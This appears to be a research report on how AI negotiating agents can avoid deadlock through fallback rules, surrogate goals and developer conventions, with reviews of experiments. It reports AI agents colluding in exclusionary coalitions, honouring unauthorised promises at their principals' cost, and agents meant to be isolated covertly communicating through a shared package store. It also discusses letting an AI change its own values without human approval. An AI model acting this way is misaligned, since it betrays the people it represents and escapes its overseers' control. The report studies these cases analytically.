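The paper's solution is a program that can renegotiate, in four steps:

1. It works out what would happen if both programs followed their usual strategies.
2. If they would waste a better outcome, each program lists the outcomes it would accept instead.
3. If the lists overlap, the programs choose an outcome that is on both, using a rule they share.
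4. If the lists don't overlap, the original clash stands.

Each program can adjust its list to suit its counterpart, so it can offer a modest outcome to a stubborn program without losing the better outcome that a flexible one would accept.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a party never expects to lose by adding certain outcomes to its list. These outcomes must be no worse for the party itself, and they can improve the counterpart's result only up to the least the counterpart could get from any Pareto-optimal deal. If both parties do this, each is guaranteed at least its own worst payoff among the Pareto-optimal deals. In the meeting example that payoff is 1 each, so the principals meet in slot 3 at worst. Aliceland and Bobbesia would each get at least 0, compared with −3 in a war.

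The guarantee is much weaker in the computing-time example. B can use at most 70 hours, so A's worst Pareto-optimal deal gives A 30 hours. B's worst gives B nothing, which is no better than a deadlock. The theorem is therefore most useful where failing to agree is worse than giving in completely. In many commercial deadlocks it is not worse, because the parties can walk away. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that the guarantee can't be made stronger under their assumptions.

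These assumptions are demanding. Both parties must know exactly what every outcome is worth to the other and choose their programs independently, and the programs must be able to read each other perfectly. Each party must also be certain that its counterpart won't respond to a longer list by becoming less generous. DiGiovanni's later agenda notes that the published program makes its fallback offer unconditionally, so a counterpart has little to lose by bargaining harder. DiGiovanni expects a conditional offer would fix this, but hasn't yet confirmed it formally.

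Language models are far from being able to read each other perfectly, but some fallbacks don't require nearly that much. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies safe improvements that rest on promises anyone can check afterwards from the players' actions. One kind is disarmament, a promise not to take certain actions. The leftover rule would be fairly easy to check this way, since a marketplace can see whether B received its 41.2 hours without knowing how A works.

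### Why a soft landing can raise demands

The main objection to a fallback is that it makes high demands less risky. Suppose B can either accept A's offer of 41.2 hours or hold out for 66.7.

| Fallback | B's hours if A gives way | B's hours if A stands firm | When holding out beats accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7 | 0 | A is more than 62% likely to give way |
| Leftover rule | 66.7 | 41.2 | There is any chance that A gives way |
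| Coin toss | 66.7 | 53.9 on average | Always |

Under the leftover rule, B's fallback depends only on A's claim, so B loses nothing by claiming more. If B claims 70 hours instead of 66.7, it still gets 41.2, but A's share falls from 33.3 to 30. A has the same incentive. If A claims all 100 hours and B claims 70, A gets 30, B gets nothing and 70 hours go unused.

A coin toss between those two extreme claims would waste nothing, but it would give A 65 hours on average and B only 35, which is 18.9 fewer than B got when both agents claimed what they thought was fair. The toss also rewards B for holding out even when A is certain to stand firm. DiGiovanni suggests that a fallback avoids such perverse incentives if it never gives an agent more than it would get by conceding completely. The leftover rule barely passes this test, and the coin toss fails it by 12.7 hours.

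Developers could also make the outcome of a disagreement slightly worse for both agents. If each agent got only 90 per cent of what the other's claim leaves, B would get 37.1 hours when A stood firm, and holding out would be worthwhile only if A were more than 14 per cent likely to give way. If each got half of what the other's claim leaves, that threshold would rise to 45 per cent. Harsher outcomes therefore discourage holding out more, but the agents lose more hours in the disputes that still happen.

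DiGiovanni replies that agents should accept a fallback only from counterparts that don't use it to demand more. This condition, called participation independence, means that an agent makes the same demands it would make if its counterpart had refused to take part in the fallback.

Suppose B thinks A is 50 per cent likely to give way. Without a fallback, holding out is worth 33.3 hours to B on average, so B accepts the 41.2 hours A offers and A gets 58.8. With the leftover rule as the fallback, B holds out, and A gets only 33.3 hours if it stands firm, so A would do better to refuse the fallback. But if B would have claimed 66.7 hours even without the rule, A gets 33.3 hours instead of 0 and should welcome the rule. If A insists on participation independence, B also has a reason not to inflate its claim, because it would then lose the fallback.

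A has to know what B would have claimed without the leftover rule, which is difficult because a log of the negotiation records only what B did claim. DiGiovanni lists this as an open problem and suggests that a surrogate goal might avoid it, because a counterpart could check that a developer had changed an agent's goal and then left the bargaining to the agent.

Participation independence may also not be enough. DiGiovanni gives the example of an agent that demands 60 per cent whether or not its counterpart takes part in the fallback, but would have demanded only 50 per cent if it had known in advance that the counterpart would refuse. Some researchers therefore want a stricter condition, foreknowledge independence, which rules this out. A developer could easily break this condition by accident. Agents trained in a market where a fallback makes deadlocks less harmful may learn to make high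 demands of everyone, and then deadlock with agents that have no fallback.

### Evidence from human arbitration

People who expect an arbitrator to split the difference have a similar reason to start from an extreme position. Final-offer arbitration, which Major League Baseball uses for salary disputes, is meant to prevent this by requiring the arbitrator to choose one side's final proposal without changing it.

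Suppose the arbitrator privately thinks B should get 50 hours. A proposes 41.2 hours for B, and B claims 66.7. A's proposal is closer, so A wins. B could have won with any claim under 58.8, which gives it a good reason to ask for less. If both sides knew the arbitrator's view, they would end up close to 50 hours, and the arbitrator's idea of fairness would have replaced their own. If they didn't know it, each might still gamble on a more ambitious proposal.

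The experimental evidence favours the objection. In laboratory experiments published in 1992, the economists Ashenfelter, Currie, Farber and Spiegel compared dispute rates under several systems. Disputes were much less common when there was no arbitrator and bargainers who failed to agree got nothing. Final-offer arbitration, which forces the arbitrator to choose between the two sides' proposals, produced at least as many disputes as conventional arbitration. These were people bargaining in a laboratory, and AI agents may respond differently.

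However, a fallback that causes more disputes can still reduce total waste. A deadlock between A and B wastes 100 hours, while a dispute settled by the leftover rule wastes 25.5. If their claims stayed the same, the rule would reduce total waste unless it made disputes about 3.9 times as common. But if both agents raised their claims to the maximum, each dispute would waste 70 hours, and the rule would increase total waste once disputes were more than about 1.4 times as common. The case for a fallback therefore depends on how much it changes the agents' claims, and nobody seems to have measured this for AI agents.

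### Agents may insist on different fallbacks

Even agents that want a fallback may disagree about which one to use, which Oesterheld and Conitzer call the selection problem. In their example, Aliceland and Bobbesia could also avoid war through an arrangement that gives Aliceland the desert whenever both demand it. Aliceland would prefer that arrangement, and Bobbesia the original one.

A and B could also disagree about which fallback to use. Tossing a coin gives A 46.1 hours on average, dividing the hours in proportion to their claims gives it 46.9, and dividing them equally gives it 50. A would therefore prefer an equal division, and B the coin toss. But these fallbacks differ by only 3.9 hours, while the agents' original proposals differed by 25.5. An agent that risked a deadlock over the fallback would be risking at least 46 hours to gain 3.9.

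Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that a player can go along with whichever improvement the others insist on, as long as no further safe improvement is possible. In the desert example, every such arrangement prevents war, so even a very compliant country benefits. They also expect players in symmetric games to settle on a symmetric arrangement because it stands out.

Compliance is riskier for A and B. If B can propose any fallback, it may propose applying the egalitarian principle whenever they disagree, which would leave a compliant A with 33.3 hours. The agents would then be repeating their original disagreement as a disagreement about fallbacks. A short list of permitted fallbacks would limit this risk, but someone has to write it before the agents meet. This is a good reason for developers to agree on a fallback in advance instead of leaving the choice to their agents.

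Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that more powerful fallbacks also give players more to argue about. Among the random games where a safe improvement existed, players had a real conflict over which one to use in about 3 per cent with Oesterheld and Conitzer's original method and about 18 per cent with token games and payments. The rate was higher because players who can pay each other can also argue about the payments.

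Developers would therefore still have to make a choice that affects who gets what. This choice should be easier than choosing a division principle, because less depends on it and the agents often won't need the fallback.

### What the Center on Long-Term Risk asks of AI companies

DiGiovanni's agenda sets out the plans of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies how to prevent catastrophic conflict between AI systems. The Center is asking for much less than a common fallback. It wants companies to avoid ruling out safe Pareto improvements when this takes little effort, and it is not pressing for expensive or far-reaching changes to training.

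The agenda gives the example of a company that forbids its AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when checking with humans is impossible, and thinks it would add very little risk. Companies may be reluctant to accept this, since the AI itself would have to judge that nobody was available.

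The agenda's other suggestions are more modest. Companies could include good explanations of safe Pareto improvements in their training data, and their staff and AI systems could consult a checklist before making hard-to-reverse commitments. The Center also plans to test when models recommend such commitments too hastily and to share the results with companies' safety teams. In DiGiovanni's experience, current models mostly reason poorly about these ideas, even when given a lot of background material.

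Much of the theory remains unsettled:

- The 2024 theorem assumes that agents commit independently. Unpublished work suggests that its main argument survives when one agent commits first, but the Center hasn't checked this precisely.
- Agents that refuse a fallback might bargain harder against those that accept one. They might do so on crude information, such as whether a counterpart uses fallbacks at all.
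- Researchers don't know whether agents need to satisfy foreknowledge independence as well as participation independence.

The last question affects how long companies can wait. If the stricter condition is necessary, surrogate goals may work only when an agent adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitment, so delay could rule them out. But DiGiovanni warns that early attempts to keep the option open could have large unintended effects on how models behave. The Center is therefore concentrating on clear mistakes in reasoning and leaving models' broader bargaining style alone.

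### Simpler devices

Ordinary commercial agents may not need anything as elaborate as a surrogate goal. The simplest device is a deadline. *LLM-X* (Lorenzoni, Alencar and Cowan, 2026) describes an exchange where two agents can trade counterproposals under explicit deadlines until they agree or the talks end. A deadline stops an agent from stalling indefinitely, but it doesn't settle who gets what. If A and B still claim 58.8 and 66.7 hours when time runs out, the talks end without a deal. An early deadline can even cause a failure, because a concession may arrive too late. Lorenzoni and colleagues tested their exchange with simple scripts instead of live language models and measured its speed and reliability, so their results don't show how deadlines would change agents' demands.

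A deadlock detector can identify stalled talks before the deadline. *Constitutional Gating and Deterministic Recovery for Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation* (Nakatsu and Wang, 2026) presents one for sales agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The agents were trying to get a meeting with a simulated fund executive, who insisted that they follow a link to a confidentiality agreement, which the agents' rules forbade. When a fixed rule detected the impasse, the system erased the agents' record of the conversation and sent a prewritten message. The agents got a meeting in all five runs with this reset and in none of the five without it.

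The comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. The runs without a reset ended as soon as the detector went off, so those agents had no chance to recover. Nakatsu and Wang also knew the executive's acceptance rules and wrote the message to satisfy them. No such message exists for A and B, who understand each other but want different splits.

The detector itself would still be useful. A marketplace could declare a deadlock when two claims exceed the hours available and neither has changed for three rounds, then apply the agreed fallback. A fixed rule seems safer than a model's judgement. When Nakatsu and Wang asked a model to write the recovery message, all five attempts failed an automatic check, although another model had approved four of them.

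Agents could also hand the dispute to a mediating program. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021) describes one that each agent can use or ignore. For those that use it, the mediator finds the actions with the highest total benefit that leave none of them worse off than before. As a fallback, it would give A all 100 hours and B none, because both agents get nothing from a deadlock and an hour is worth twice as much to A. If it started from the leftover rule instead of from deadlock, B would keep its 41.2 hours and A would get all 25.5 unused hours. The mediator applies the utilitarian principle to whatever gains are left, so it isn't neutral, and developers who adopted it would be choosing that principle for every dispute it settled.

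Referring a dispute to humans requires the least agreement beforehand, because the principals decide for themselves. It can also reveal that the principals have little to disagree about. Suppose B's principal needs only 40 hours by Friday. B has been refusing 41.2 hours over a notion of fairness that its principal may not care about, and a single question would settle the matter. But people are slow, and a company whose agents make thousands of deals a day can't review every dispute. The principals may also disagree about fairness as firmly as their agents did. And if the agents expect people to resolve every failed negotiation, they have less reason to settle by themselves.

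Developers could combine referral with an automatic fallback. The agents would first send both proposals to their principals, and the leftover rule would apply if nobody settled the dispute by a deadline. B's principal would get at least 41.2 hours by Friday, even if nobody read the message.

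## The case against any agreement between developers

Even a modest fallback rule takes a choice away from the principals whose computing hours are at stake. A's principal might prefer to lose the hours this once so that B learns not to hold out, but under a fallback agreed between developers, A would settle for 33.3 hours anyway. Opponents of an agreement would leave such choices to principals and expect competition and experience to correct the bad ones. Lawyers, economists and developers have each made part of this case, mostly without bargaining agents in mind.

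### Loyalty to the principal

The law already has rules for people who negotiate on someone else's behalf. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency*, a standard summary of American agency law, requires an agent to act loyally for the principal's benefit. An estate agent who accepted a low offer for a house to give the buyer a fair share of the gains would breach that duty. The American Bar Association's model rules likewise leave the decision to settle a case with the client, even if the lawyer thinks the other side's offer is reasonable.

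These duties don't bind software directly, because the Restatement treats a computer program as a tool of the person using it. Some scholars want developers to build the same loyalty into AI anyway. Aguirre, Dempsey, Surden and Reiner argued in their 2020 paper *AI Loyalty* that systems which advise people or act for them should serve those people's interests, as a good doctor or lawyer would, and should be open about any conflict of interest.

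By this standard, a shared division principle looks like a breach of trust. Suppose the developers have agreed on the egalitarian principle, so A takes 33.3 hours. If B would have settled for the Kalai-Smorodinsky split, A's principal loses 25.5 hours to a rule they had no say in.

Developers have their own reasons for not wanting to be the judge. In March 2026, OpenAI explained why its models follow a chain of command, which ranks whose instructions take priority, instead of weighing each instruction against the company's view of what is good for society. Weighing instructions that way, it wrote, would leave OpenAI "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a related warning from the latest version of the company's behaviour document that a model undermines human agency if it privately decides what someone "really" wants. An agent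 would make that mistake if it accepted 41.2 hours for B because it was sure that B's principal would, on reflection, see that this was fair.

The loyalty argument also treats a developer's neutrality between buyers and sellers as a problem, whereas one of the better arguments for a common principle treats it as an advantage. A developer with customers on both sides of many deals can be neutral, which makes agreement easier. But a lawyer who represented both sides of a sale and had no preference about the price would have a conflict of interest, and neither client would be reassured by the neutrality.

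Agency law does allow a principal to consent to conduct that would otherwise be disloyal, provided the agent deals in good faith and discloses the facts that matter. A default that the principal knows about and can switch off is therefore much easier to defend than a hidden one, though a line in the terms of service that nobody reads would be poor evidence of consent.

Loyalty is also a weak argument for stubbornness. Most principals would rather have 33.3 hours than none, so an agent that deadlocks over its own idea of fairness is disloyal too. Strict loyalty would mean that agents have no fairness norms except those their principals give them. That would prevent deadlocks over norms that neither principal cares about. But a principal who types "get me some computing time by Friday" hasn't chosen between Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky, and the agent must still decide which offers to refuse.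 If the developer chooses no default, the agent will rely on whatever the model picked up in training.

Loyalty is a strong objection to a division rule that principals can't change. It is a much weaker objection to a fallback that applies only when there would otherwise be no deal, unless the fallback encourages the other side to claim more.

### One mistake, made everywhere

A second argument comes from economics. In a 1968 lecture, Hayek described competition as a procedure for discovering facts that nobody would otherwise know. Nobody knows which bargaining norm works best for AI agents, and if every developer adopts the same one, there will be nothing to compare it with.

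A shared rule would also give every system that follows it the same weaknesses. B's bluff that it can use all 100 hours wins it 8.8 extra hours under Kalai-Smorodinsky, but none under the Nash or the egalitarian principle. If a quarter of B's counterparts followed Kalai-Smorodinsky and the rest followed either of the other two, the bluff would win 2.2 hours on average. If all of them followed Kalai-Smorodinsky, it would win 8.8 hours every time, and people would put far more effort into perfecting it.

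Kleinberg and Raghavan found a related effect in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), a theoretical study of firms that rank job applicants. When several firms adopt the same algorithm, their decisions can become worse overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than the method each firm used before. Firms that judge separately make different mistakes, so an applicant whom one firm wrongly rejects may still find a job at another. Similarly, if developers shared a fairness rule, a principal whom it treats badly could not avoid it by switching to another developer's system.

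Anthropic has a similar worry about rules for a single company's models. It grants that specific rules make a model's actions more predictable and easier to test, and it uses a few where the stakes are very high. But it mostly prefers broad principles, because a model can apply a rule badly in unforeseen situations. An agreement among developers would have to cover bargaining over computing time, salaries, legal settlements and many other things, including some that the developers hadn't thought of.

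The deadlocks that might make the agreement enforce itself could also make a bad rule hard to replace. If somebody invented a Rule 3 that would give developers X and Y 4 each, instead of the 3 and 2 they get under Rule 1, neither could switch alone without causing deadlocks. Both would gain by switching together, but each may wait for the other. Farrell and Saloner showed in 1985 that an industry can stay on an inferior standard even when every firm would prefer the new one, because no firm is sure that the others will follow.

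The strength of this objection depends on what developers standardise. A flawed fallback does less damage than a flawed division principle because it affects only failed negotiations. Developers could also avoid much of the lock-in by setting a date to review the rule and switching together. Experiments with bargaining norms have a drawback that most product experiments don't, because the variety that lets people compare norms also makes agents deadlock. Independence may not produce much variety anyway, since many deployers build on models from a few developers. A mistake in one popular model would already reach many negotiations.

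### Conventions that agents form unaided

Developers might not need to agree on anything if their agents can work out conventions for themselves. There is good evidence that language models can do this in simple cases. In an experiment published in 2025, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli put agents in groups of 24 to 200 and repeatedly paired them at random. Both agents in a pair picked a name from a list, and they were rewarded if the names matched and penalized if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its own recent rounds and didn't know it belonged to a group. The groups nevertheless settled on a common name.

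However, groups tended to settle on certain names even when single agents had shown no preference between them, so testing one agent at a time would have missed the bias. A small group of agents that always used a different name could also get all the others to switch once it was large enough. In a market, a company with enough agents that always followed a norm suiting its customers might get other companies' agents to adopt it.

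The names were also all worth the same to both agents, whereas A and B want different splits. An older simulation by Axtell, Epstein and Young, with much simpler agents, comes closer to bargaining. Two agents each demand 30, 50 or 70 per cent of a sum, and both get nothing if the demands exceed 100. Agents usually make the demand that would have done best against the demands they remember. Many populations settle on an even split, but in some, agents spend a long time demanding either 30 or 70. If three in seven agents demand 30 and the rest demand 70, both demands earn 30 on average. Demanding 50 earns only 21.4, so no agent gains by switching to it, even though about a third of meetings leave both agents with nothing.

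The researchers then gave each agent one of two meaningless labels. In some runs, agents with one label came to demand 70 from agents with the other, who learned to accept 30. This convention avoids deadlock but is unfair, and no agent in the disadvantaged group can improve its position by demanding more on its own.

*SCARCE* (Kumar, Abebe and colleagues, 2026) tested current language models in a situation much like the computing-time example. Five coding agents each had to rebuild a program from its executable file and documentation, usually with a deadline of 25 minutes and a budget of 1,000 credits. They could run code only on one shared machine. Before each turn, every agent stated how long it wanted and what it would pay. The agents could then message each other privately before voting on the order. Their instructions made the bids the main criterion. The researchers used three models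 as judges to sort the agents' behavior into 21 categories, and audited more than 1,500 runs.

The newer and larger models added many practices of their own to the auction. They took turns, returned favours and formed lasting alliances. One agent proposed breaking ties by task number, lowest first, and another later cited this as the board's established rule. The table gives the percentage of negotiating rounds in which some of these behaviours appeared.

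| Model | Returning favours | Forming a coalition | Protecting a reputation | Coalition that shuts others out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 19 | 14 | 30 | 2 |
| GLM-5.3 | 18 | 27 | 6 | none |
| GLM-5.2 | 21 | 16 | 1 | 6 |
| Kimi K3 | 13 | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4 | none | none | none |
| Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5 | none | none | none | none |

When GLM-5.3 agents couldn't remember earlier rounds, all four behaviours the researchers compared, including returning favours and forming coalitions, fell to zero.

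The results on fairness are mixed. Some agents outbid others for a place, then gave it up because a rival was close to its deadline. An agent that started with 500 extra credits did not dominate for long. It took first place in 45 per cent of rounds while it had more than two thirds of its budget, but in only 11 per cent once it had less than a third. An even share among five agents would be 20 per cent. But some coalitions gave turns to a favoured member over agents with similar needs. Kumar and colleagues worry that stronger agents could form coalitions that cheaper ones can't join, leaving the users of cheap agents worse off. They also compare two agents that regularly alternate turns to bidders who rig an auction by taking turns to win, which raises a question of competition law.

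Kumar and colleagues haven't established whether the conventions improved results overall, and the friendlier arrangements often broke down into bidding wars late in a run. They also leave groups that mix different models to future work, though these groups matter most when developers don't coordinate.

The experiment is also awkward evidence for leaving everything to the agents, because the researchers supplied a fallback procedure. If the agents failed to agree, a scheduler combined their votes or chose an allocation itself, so a disagreement never left the machine idle for good. The agents developed their conventions with this procedure in place, which fits the case for agreeing on a fallback at least as well as the case for agreeing on nothing.

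Emergent conventions can also conflict with an agent's loyalty to its principal. Some agents gave up a better turn to honour an unauthorised promise to another agent. One of them explained that "a commitment that only holds when it's free isn't a commitment". That attitude is admirable in a trading partner, but the agent's principal bore the loss. Conventions can also spread where nobody wanted agents to be in contact. Kumar and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which about 1,200 agents that were meant to work in isolation turned a shared store of software packages into a message board, with conventions such as HOLD and VETO.

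Torges thinks norms might emerge among developers as well as among agents. Two companies could release early systems that bargain badly with each other, then adjust each system separately until the two bargained well, without understanding the cause of the problem. But this takes repeated attempts and working feedback, and Torges expects it to depend heavily on how fast and smoothly AI develops. Agents that share a computer every day can fail a few times while they learn. Two companies negotiating a merger get one attempt, and agents handling a military crisis might not survive a failed one. Negotiation logs also provide poor feedback, because failures with different causes look so alike in them.

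### What developers already publish

Each developer can also announce its own defaults without meeting with competitors, and let everyone else respond. Three large companies already publish documents on how their models should behave. The rules described below are relevant to how an agent should negotiate, though none specifies a division principle.

The clearest guidance comes from the January 2026 version of *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses to train its models. It distinguishes Claude's principals from other people and agents. A counterpart in a negotiation belongs to the second group, so Claude should be honest and considerate towards it without representing its interests. Claude should be courteous to other AI agents that are courteous in return, but it needn't follow their instructions and may treat them with suspicion if they turn hostile. If Claude were negotiating for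 B, it shouldn't claim that B needs 100 hours, but it could still ask for all 70 that B can use.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* arranges the guidance around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the outer limits, businesses that build on its models direct their applications within those limits, and users direct the work within the limits set by both. One of the values, care, covers attention to the circumstances of people affected and respect for social and professional norms. How care would apply to A and B is open to argument, because professional norms differ widely, and a used-car dealer would probably give A quite different advice from a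 family mediator.

Microsoft published a draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* in September 2026. It runs to 37 pages and should guide the company's models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, described it as a constitution of sorts (Reuters, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*). The code is mainly concerned with human control. THE Journal reported in September 2026 that the draft puts human control above finishing a task, and that a model must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. An agent built to that standard and ordered never to settle for less than 55 hours should presumably let the deal collapse and report back.

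Although Anthropic and OpenAI are rivals, their documents both put the principal in charge within limits that the developer sets, and both call for honesty. If OpenAI's models are as truthful with counterparts as with users, the two companies have separately arrived at a default that would prevent bluffs like B's. That is evidence for going without an agreement, though honesty doesn't determine who gets the hours.

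Publishing a rule can also partly replace an agreement. If X announces that its agents follow Rule 1, Y does best to match it, and the two developers never have to speak. But each has a reason to announce its own favourite first, and if they announce different rules on the same day, their agents will deadlock. Announcements are also easy to withdraw. OpenAI has replaced its *Model Spec* (2025) at least once since publishing it in October of that year. Frequent revision is useful for experimenting, but it means other companies can't rely much on the document.

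A published default may also be overridden as soon as a principal asks for more. Mowshowitz notes that users can explicitly override many of the principles in the Model Spec, and that hints are enough to override its weakest defaults. If OpenAI put a norm of fair splits at that lowest level, "get me as many hours as you can" would probably override it. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases.

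Precise documents would at least make a clash predictable. If A's developer published the Kalai-Smorodinsky formula and B's developer published the egalitarian one, anyone could work out that the two agents' claims would total more than 100 hours. The agents would still deadlock unless one developer changed its default, a principal stepped in, or the marketplace where they met had a tie-breaking rule.

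## How often AI agents fail to reach deals, and why

Conflicting rules cause deadlock between A and B only if both agents insist on their own rule. In experiments, language-model agents miss anywhere from none to nearly all of the deals open to them, depending on the set-up, and few of these failures look like conflicts over fairness. The clearest evidence that such a conflict can stop agents from cooperating dates from 2021 and doesn't involve language models.

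### The first direct test

Stastny and colleagues had two agents choose repeatedly between two concerts, Bach and Stravinsky. If both choose Bach, the first agent gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2. If they choose differently, both get 0. Under the utilitarian principle, Bach is best because it has the higher total. Under the egalitarian principle, Stravinsky is best because the worse-off agent gets 2 instead of 1. Under the Nash principle, the agents should toss a coin to pick the concert, which gives the first an average of 3 and the second 1.5. Neither agent gains from a mismatch, so one agent cheating the other can't explain a result of 0.

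The agents learned by trial and error, using one of two methods. With LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), an agent takes into account how its own behaviour changes what its counterpart learns, and the researchers don't give it a principle to follow. With the other method, a form of tit-for-tat, the researchers chose a welfare function and trained the agent to maximise it and to punish a counterpart that seemed to be cheating. Some of these agents had a utilitarian welfare function, and others had one that deducts points for inequality.

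LOLA agents coordinated in the game Bach or Stravinsky when they played the partner they had trained with. But some training runs settled on Bach and others on Stravinsky, so agents from different runs often failed to coordinate. In the prisoner's dilemma, which has only one cooperative outcome, agents from different runs cooperated. The failures therefore seem to come from having two good outcomes to choose between, not just from playing an unfamiliar partner.

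The paper's appendix gives figures for a second game, in which two agents collect coins on a grid. They can pick up some coins only by acting together, and these coins benefit one agent more than the other. Two utilitarian agents always go for the shared coins, while agents that dislike inequality sometimes let the one that gains less take a coin for itself. The table shows how well pairs of tit-for-tat agents did, where 0 is complete failure and 1 is the best possible result under one of the two welfare functions.

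| First agent | Second agent utilitarian | Second agent inequality-averse | Second agent flexible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Inequality-averse | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Flexible | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Agents with different welfare functions lose nearly everything in one arrangement and almost nothing in the other, probably because only one arrangement produces conflicting claims. When the inequality-averse agent is the one that gains less, it takes extra coins, and its utilitarian counterpart treats this as cheating and punishes it. If the agents swap functions, the inequality-averse agent would tolerate its counterpart taking extra coins, but the utilitarian agent never takes them. Half of the possible pairings in the computing-time example are harmless for the same reason.

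The flexible agents could follow either function. They switched when a counterpart seemed to be following the other one, and punished only behaviour that fitted neither. Making one agent flexible raised the score from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent was flexible. But in the concert game, a flexible second agent gets 1 instead of 2 when it meets a utilitarian agent that does not switch.

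Stastny and colleagues also proved that when two stubborn agents follow equilibrium strategies for different principles, neither can get more than the smaller of its payoffs under those principles. In the concert game, the limit is 2 for the first agent and 1 for the second. If an agent is designed to exceed its limit against every counterpart, some of them can exploit it.

These experiments used small trained agents, not language models, and the agents couldn't talk to each other. The results show that normative disagreement can cause deadlock, but not how common such deadlock is among agents that negotiate in words.

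### How often language models miss a deal

Researchers have since tested language models on games like the concert game, usually under its older name, Battle of the Sexes. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), every model tested coordinated better over successive rounds, but coordination dropped sharply when the agents had selfish personalities. Communication did not reliably help. In *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025), GPT-4o agents without messages went from almost complete mismatch to moderate coordination, and they did worse when they could exchange messages.

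Negotiations over goods and prices are closer to commercial use. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, a seller makes a product for 30 a unit and a buyer resells it for 60. They have ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a payment, and only the buyer knows whether demand is high or low. Perfectly rational players, the benchmark, would reach a deal every time, in 1.25 rounds on average. When each model bargained with a copy of itself, only 24 of 2,160 negotiations failed, and none of the failures involved a developer's strongest model.

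Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, studied negotiation between AI agents using two technical standards. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) covers how agents find each other, delegate tasks and negotiate, and Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data. Neither standard specifies what makes a good deal. In the main test, two agents divided 100 units each of two goods. One agent valued the first good twice as highly as the second, and the other did the reverse. The benchmark was the division with the highest combined value, in which each agent gets all of the good it prefers.

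*Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) set a harder task. Two agents with private projects shared a pool of resources. They could send up to five messages each before placing separate orders. If their combined orders exceeded the supply of any resource, both agents got nothing for that round. The study used only scenarios in which every model could find the best joint plan when working alone with all the facts.

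*Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (Zhou, Chen and Li, 2026) describes a traffic simulation in which one agent bargained for self-driving cars and another for human drivers. Each claimed a share of the road, and they had five rounds to bring their claims down to the space available. If they failed, a fallback rule divided the road in proportion to the number of vehicles each agent represented.

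Two other papers found much higher failure rates. *Protocol Compression Changes Which Party Pays* (2026) counted an impasse as a failure only if an acceptable deal existed, which matches the definition of deadlock. *Diversity Without Fidelity* (2026) simulated negotiations with four families of models and used scripted agents to confirm that agreement was possible.

| Task | Models | Runs | Share without a deal |
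|---|---|---|---|
| Supply contract, same model on both sides | Nine from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba | 2,160 | 1.1% |
| Supply contract, different developers | GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro, Qwen3-Max | 1,440 | 0% |
| Two goods, free conversation | Two of Meta's Llama models | 60 | 7% and 10% |
| Two goods, fixed message format | The same two | 120 | 0% |
| Shared resources | Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 mini, Qwen 3.5 Flash | 2,880 rounds in 720 games | 15.7% |
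| Road space | Gemma3-12B | 1,080 | 30.6% |
| Talks between organisations' agents, baseline condition | Three pairs | 241 | 42% |
| Multi-agent simulation, without a ledger | GPT-4.1, GPT-5.2, Gemini, DeepSeek | 315 | 99.7% |

Averaging these rates would be meaningless because the tasks are so different. Some of the figures also need correcting. Albayaydh and Zhao reread the three apparent failures behind the 10 per cent figure and found that two were real agreements their software had missed. In one, the agent had stated the agreed split without using the word "ACCEPT". That model's true failure rate was about 3 per cent. They also tried a task in which three agents had to agree on the same assignment of five jobs within six rounds, and only 1 of 24 attempts succeeded. They suspect that the strict message format and the difficulty of the task caused the failures.

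A low failure rate isn't always a good sign. The weakest models in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, despite instructions not to. Delay also lost the agents more than failed deals did. Failed deals cost them 1.1 per cent of the possible gains, but the total loss rose to about a third when the researchers charged for each extra round. The researchers chose the size of that charge, so the higher figure is a stress test, not an estimate of what a real company would lose.

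### Agents from different developers

If separately trained language models had incompatible norms, pairs from different developers should fail more often than pairs of the same model. The evidence so far mostly suggests the opposite. In the supply-contract experiment, all 1,440 negotiations between the three developers' strongest models ended in a deal. In the shared-resources game, orders exceeded supply in 12 per cent of rounds between different developers' models and 19 per cent between copies of one model, based on averages of the published rates. When goals conflicted most, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 mini failed in 10.6 per cent of rounds with each other, while Claude failed in 30.0 per cent with a copy of itself and GPT-5 mini in 22.7 per cent.

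Older models show a similar pattern. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) tested AI buyers against a seller running on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. As buyers, three OpenAI models reached a deal in 79 to 89 per cent of negotiations, and two Google models did so in 70 and 80 per cent.

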